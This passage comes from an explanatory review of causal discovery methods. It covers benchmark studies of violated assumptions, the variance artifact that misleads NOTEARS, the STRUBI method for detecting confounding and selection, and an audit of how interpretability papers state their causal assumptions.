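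The attention gap in the Aunt Sally graph was easy to notice because researchers already understood induction. The scores for error nodes would not have revealed it. They measure only what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so even a graph with no error nodes could omit the reason the model attended to "Sally".

The closest equivalent of the worm experiment would be to change the first "Aunt" in the prompt and let attention respond freely. If the prediction changed by much more than the arrows in the graph implied, the graph would be missing something. Researchers could then test whether attention was responsible by repeating the run with the original attention patterns restored, much as Randi and colleagues used mutants to compare signalling with and without one channel.

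## What wrong assumptions cost, and which can be detected

Most of the examples so far break one assumption completely. In real data, assumptions are often only slightly wrong, and several may be wrong at once. Researchers have tested how quickly accuracy falls in such cases by running many methods on the same data while breaking one assumption after another.

### Thirty-three violations in simulated time series

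*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten causal discovery methods on simulated time series. In the basic model, each variable is a weighted sum of values (mostly past ones) of the variables that affect it, plus noise. The study violated this model's assumptions in 33 ways, each at five levels of severity. These included noisy measurements, hidden common causes, effects that cancel out, non-linear effects, missing values and links that change over time. For most violations, the study simulated 8,000 systems of five or seven variables. In total, it made more than 30 million attempts at causal discovery.

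They measured error by counting missing and invented links and dividing by the number of true links. If a system has ten links and a method finds seven and invents one, the method's error is (3 + 1)/10, or 0.4. A method that reports no links has an error of 1. Each method gives every possible link a score, and the researchers used whichever cut-off produced the lowest error. They could do this only because they knew the true graph, so someone working with real data should expect larger errors.

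The table shows the average error for six of the methods over all the violations. A method needs a limit on how many steps back it looks for causes, and the last two columns show what happened when this limit was wrong.

| Method | Correct limit | Two steps too short | Two steps too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Granger-type regression | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
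| PCMCI+ | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Cross-correlation | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

If the lag limit is too short, the methods miss any link at a longer lag. The true links were spread evenly over three or four lags, so on average about 58% of them were beyond the limit. This alone accounts for an error of 0.58. A limit that is too long does much less harm, so Stein and colleagues suggest overestimating it when in doubt.

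The study can't show which of the 33 violations does the most harm. The researchers set the severity of each one separately, aiming for a range from a slight effect on cross-correlation to, where possible, cross-correlation doing no better than chance. Methods can be compared fairly under the same violation, but the researchers warn against comparing violations with each other. They also left out feedback loops and slow sampling, which were among the most damaging problems described in earlier sections.

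Overall, the Granger-type method was the most accurate, by a small margin, at finding which variables affect which when the exact lag didn't matter. Its weak points fit the earlier calculations. Its error on lagged links was only 0.05 when hidden causes reached several variables at the same moment, but 0.46 when a hidden variable acted with delays. The method also got worse as systems grew. With random shocks shared by all variables, its error rose from 0.37 for five variables to 0.52 for twelve, while VAR-LiNGAM's stayed near 0.25.

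Violations can also make each other worse, so a method that tolerates each of two problems separately may fail when a dataset has both. The Granger-type method had an error of about 0.4 when variables shared either random shocks or measurement noise. When they shared both, its error was 0.99, barely better than reporting nothing, and even the best of the ten methods had an error of 0.93.

### Combining methods

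Because the methods had different weaknesses, Stein and colleagues tried combining their outputs. A simple average of all ten had an error of 0.39, slightly below that of the best single method. A weighted combination, with weights learned from separate simulations, lowered the error to 0.36. The improvement was largest when data were missing. For links within a single time step, no combination beat the best single method.

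The combinations also did better than any single method on 500 sets of real river measurements, where the direction of flow gives the true links. Their errors were between 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the best single method and 0.76 for the Granger-type one. The simple average did best, so the benefit did not depend on weights fitted to simulated data.

Combining methods works only if they make different mistakes. All ten methods assume accurate measurements and a mechanism that stays the same over time. If they all produce the same false link for the same reason, averaging their results will not remove it.

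### A benchmark that gives away the answer

A method can also score well because simulated data contain a clue that real data lack. This happened with differentiable causal discovery, a family of methods that search for a graph by adjusting the strengths of all its links in small steps. To avoid loops, they use a quantity that is zero only when the graph has none. In NOTEARS, a well-known method from 2018, two variables with links of strength a and b in opposite directions give

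2 · cosh(ab) − 2

which is zero only if at least one of the links is missing.

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 methods under eight assumption violations, using data without a time order. The table gives the average number of wrong links that NOTEARS and the PC algorithm described earlier produced in linear systems of ten variables. Random graphs had about 26 wrong links.

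| Violation | NOTEARS | PC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Missing values | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Cancelling effects | 2.7 | 13.9 |
| Noise level differs between two parts of the data | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 |
| Successive observations depend on each other | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| Measurement noise | 12.5 | 19.4 |
| All variables rescaled to the same variance | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| Non-linear effects | 19.0 | 17.1 |

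Yi and colleagues conclude that differentiable methods are robust to all violations of their assumptions except rescaling, meaning that the methods usually do as well as or better than their competitors. Violations can still do harm. For example, measurement noise increased NOTEARS's errors eightfold.

The result for rescaling is the most revealing, because rescaling changes only the units of measurement. Alexander Reisach and colleagues had reported the problem in 2021. In typical simulations, each variable adds its own noise to what it receives from its causes, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects. Suppose Y = X + e, where X and e each have variance 1. Y then has variance 2. Apart from a sparsity penalty, NOTEARS chooses the graph that leaves the least total variance unexplained:

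| Data | Unexplained if X → Y | Unexplained if Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| X in units ten times smaller | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 |

With the original data, the method picks the correct direction. After rescaling, the two directions tie. Recording X in millimetres instead of centimetres makes the method pick the wrong direction. PC is unaffected because it uses only correlations, which do not depend on units.

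The clue is strong enough to use without any causal reasoning. One baseline in the study sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. It made 11.2 errors on the original data, fewer than PC, but 30.7 after rescaling, more than random graphs. A good score on unscaled simulations is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real data, where units are often arbitrary.

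This does not rule out differentiable methods. Yi and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that a different measure of fit can make linear versions insensitive to scale. The non-linear versions they tested also got worse after rescaling, though most still beat PC.

### Corporate decisions and company accounts

Simulations show what a violation does when researchers create it, but not which violations a real dataset contains. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) measured the violations in a dataset they call CauFin. It follows 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, recording 71 types of corporate action, such as changes in personnel, and 11 items from the companies' accounts, such as revenue and net income.

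Three annotators judged whether each type of action directly affects each item. They labelled 222 pairs direct and 429 not direct, and the researchers left out 130 uncertain ones. The labels are expert judgements about accounting, not results of experiments, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen direct pair above a randomly chosen pair that is not direct. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comparisons use only pairs that involve the same action. If an action directly affects two items and does not directly affect three others, there are six comparisons, and a method that gets five right scores 0.83. Direct effects were more common among rare actions, so comparing pairs across actions could have distorted the result if a method's rankings merely reflected how often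 each action occurs.

Six causal discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700. Plain cross-correlation, which makes no attempt to separate direct from indirect effects, scored 0.824.

This gap exaggerates the advantage of cross-correlation. Annotators labelled some account items as direct for many actions and others for almost none. A rule that ignores the company data and scores each pair by how often annotators linked the same item to other actions reaches 0.860. Ranking pairs within each item removes this advantage. Cross-correlation then scored 0.643 and the best discovery method, a Granger test, scored 0.579, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The discovery methods failed to beat a much simpler one, but the evidence that they are worse is weaker than the first comparison suggests. PCMCI+ was also too slow to tune fully.

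### Too few events or wrong assumptions?

Low scores could mean that the data contain too few events or that the methods' assumptions are wrong. To measure how much rare events limit detection, Jonnalagedda and colleagues added artificial effects of known size to the real data and checked how often a simple test found them. The test compares companies that take an action with companies that do not. For an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, an action had to occur about 752 times to give an 80% chance of detection. Forty of the 71 actions occurred less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs.

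The test can still detect some of these 132 pairs, because some of the real effects may be larger. It found 37% of them, compared with 69% of the other direct pairs. The difference suggests that many misses come from a shortage of data, which more years of records would reduce.

The researchers also tested for errors that more data would not fix. If the expert graph is correct and the usual assumptions hold, an action that does not directly affect an item should show no association with it once the item's direct causes are held constant. A direct cause should still show an association when the other direct causes are held constant. The researchers ran this test on items that measure flows, such as revenue, and took each item's causes from the expert graph rather than finding them with an algorithm.

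The expected separation did not appear. Holding the other causes constant lowered AUROC from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled accounts. Between 64% and 83% of the associations detected for pairs labelled not direct remained, depending on how the accounts were expressed. A more flexible, non-linear test also gave lower scores after conditioning. More data would only make these unwanted associations clearer.

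Something besides a shortage of data is therefore wrong, but the test can't show what. The graph may omit a cause, or companies may differ in some unrecorded way that affects both their decisions and their accounts. The annotators may also have mislabelled some pairs, although a statistical analysis of their disagreements suggested that this explains only a few of the associations. The effects of different actions are also hard to separate, because the typical action happens in the same quarter as another action by the same company 89% of the time.

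### Which assumptions can be checked

CauFin shows that an analyst can check some requirements before running any discovery method. Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend measuring at least these:

- **Heavy tails:** even after the researchers capped extreme values, the top 1% of rows carried between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares. A least-squares fit can then depend mostly on a few hundred rows.
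- **Persistence:** five of the 11 items changed so slowly that they were hard to distinguish from random walks. For the most persistent item, almost 90,000 records were worth only about 3,600 independent ones.
- **Too few events:** planting artificial effects shows how often an action must occur before a test can find an effect of a given size.

Recorded data cannot in general verify causal sufficiency or faithfulness. The data can sometimes reveal a violation, such as when two cancelling routes both run through measured variables, but finding none does not show that the assumption holds. The most direct check for either assumption is an intervention. The table sorts the main assumptions from this and earlier sections.

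| Assumption | Can recorded data check it? | Can an intervention check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few extreme values do not dominate the fit | Yes | Not needed |
| The series do not drift like random walks | Yes | Not needed |
| Events are common enough to show their effects | Yes, for a chosen effect size | Not needed |
| Two variables have no hidden common cause | Not in general | Yes, by forcing one and comparing its effect with the observed association |
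| Effects do not cancel | Not in general | Yes, by changing a variable on one of the routes |
| The wiring diagram includes every channel | Not in general | Partly, by stimulating one part and looking for unexplained responses |
| A network encodes its variables linearly | No | Not by interchange interventions alone |
| The chosen variables put a system's boundary in the right place | No | No |
| Untested inputs use the same mechanism as tested ones | No | Only for inputs that someone then tests |

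The last three remain open even with full access to a system. Because of the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps described earlier, success on interchange interventions can't show which kind of map is right. Where to draw a boundary depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain, and no experiment can settle that. A claim about all future inputs goes beyond any tests already run.

Interventions also rely on assumptions, such as that a drug affects only its intended target. Researchers can test these assumptions with further interventions, but each new test relies on another assumption they have not yet checked.

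### Using changes between environments

Many researchers can't intervene but have data from several environments, such as different hospitals or laboratory conditions. A change between environments can serve as a natural experiment. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, use such changes to look for hidden confounding and selection bias, which arises when the values of some variables affect which cases enter the dataset.

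The STRUBI method assumes that mechanisms change rarely and independently. So if the mechanisms of several recorded variables keep changing in the same environments, an unrecorded variable probably links them.

For example, suppose a dataset contains ice cream prices, ice cream sales, the number of sharks near a beach and the number of shark attacks. Prices affect sales, and the number of sharks affects attacks. Summer weather, which nobody recorded, affects both sales and attacks. If one year has an unusually long summer, sales will be higher at any given price, and attacks will be higher for any given number of sharks. The mechanisms for sales and attacks will appear to change together, while those for prices and shark numbers stay the same.

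Selection leaves a different pattern. Suppose the dataset includes only the days a newspaper covered, which are those with high sales or many attacks. If the newspaper changes its standard for coverage, the recorded sales and attacks change. The recorded prices and shark numbers change too, because they affect sales and attacks and so help determine which days are covered.

STRUBI distinguishes the two cases by calculating

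coverage = number of variables that change together / number of those variables and all their recorded causes, direct or indirect

In the weather example, two variables change and the full set has four, so coverage is 0.5. In the newspaper example it is 1. The method reports selection if coverage is at least 0.6, and confounding if it is lower.

This rule can give the wrong answer when a dataset records few causes. If the analyst has only sales and attacks, coverage is 1 in both examples, so STRUBI would report selection even when the weather is the cause. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that a confounder can produce full coverage, but argue that selection is often the simpler explanation in such cases. This argument holds only if at least one of the variables causes another, and neither sales nor attacks causes the other.

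Two tests of STRUBI used the T-cell data described at the start. The first created confounding by removing the measurements of PKC, a protein that affects several others. STRUBI reported confounding and identified three of the four proteins that PKC directly affects, along with two that it affects indirectly. The second created selection bias by keeping only cells with high PKC and then removing the PKC measurements. STRUBI reported selection and found six of PKC's eight direct and indirect causes, plus three proteins that the reference graph does not count as causes.

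The test shows that the method can work on real measurements, but the researchers created the biases and gave the method the reference graph. STRUBI still assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and its guarantees do not cover systems with loops, such as T cells. It also needs enough environments to tell whether mechanisms change together by chance, and the simulations used twice as many environments as variables. STRUBI replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with assumptions about how mechanisms change, which may be easier to defend when researchers know what differed between the environments.

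### Stating assumptions in interpretability papers

Readers can check an assumption only if they know a method relies on it. Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the interpretability papers they audited. They first read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Six discussed some of their assumptions and four stated none. None of the ten included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, though three examined how sensitive their results were.

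Their main complaint is that papers use a score as if it established the cause. By their count, five of the ten papers did this fully and three partly. For instance, a large patching effect can come from a route that is normally inactive. Changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a latent shows that the latent can affect the output, but not that it is one of the model's basic units.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the audit to cover different methods, and one person classified them. For the larger sample of 30, the two coders saw little more than titles and abstracts, and they often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The audit therefore supports the claim that such sections are uncommon in prominent papers,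 but it does not give a reliable rate for the field.

Lin and Liu propose a rule based on practice in econometrics. A paper that makes a causal claim should:

1. Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a finding that would count against it.
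5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They apply this to a well-known study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The study would have had to state that its circuit included every route the model uses for the task and that patching did not activate other routes. Both statements are testable, so reviewers could have asked for evidence of each.

Some researchers might object that interpretability is engineering and does not need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu answer that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. They accept that authors could fill the new section with standard phrases, and want reviewers to look for real tests. This risk seems serious, because a sentence such as "we assume the circuit is complete" would satisfy a checklist without helping anyone find out whether the circuit is complete.

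Disclosing a known problem can help researchers correct it sooner. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, stated what their attribution graphs missed by holding attention fixed, and a follow-up paper addressed that gap later the same year. But disclosure doesn't make a method more accurate. Causal discovery papers often state their assumptions, and the methods that Stein and colleagues tested still made large errors when those assumptions were false.

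Authors also can't disclose an assumption they haven't noticed. Stein and colleagues point out that most causal discovery methods state no assumption about the scale or quality of the data, although the simulations used to test them often include one. NOTEARS had been in use for about three years before Reisach and colleagues showed how much it depended on the units of measurement. They found this by rescaling the data, which anyone could have done from the start.
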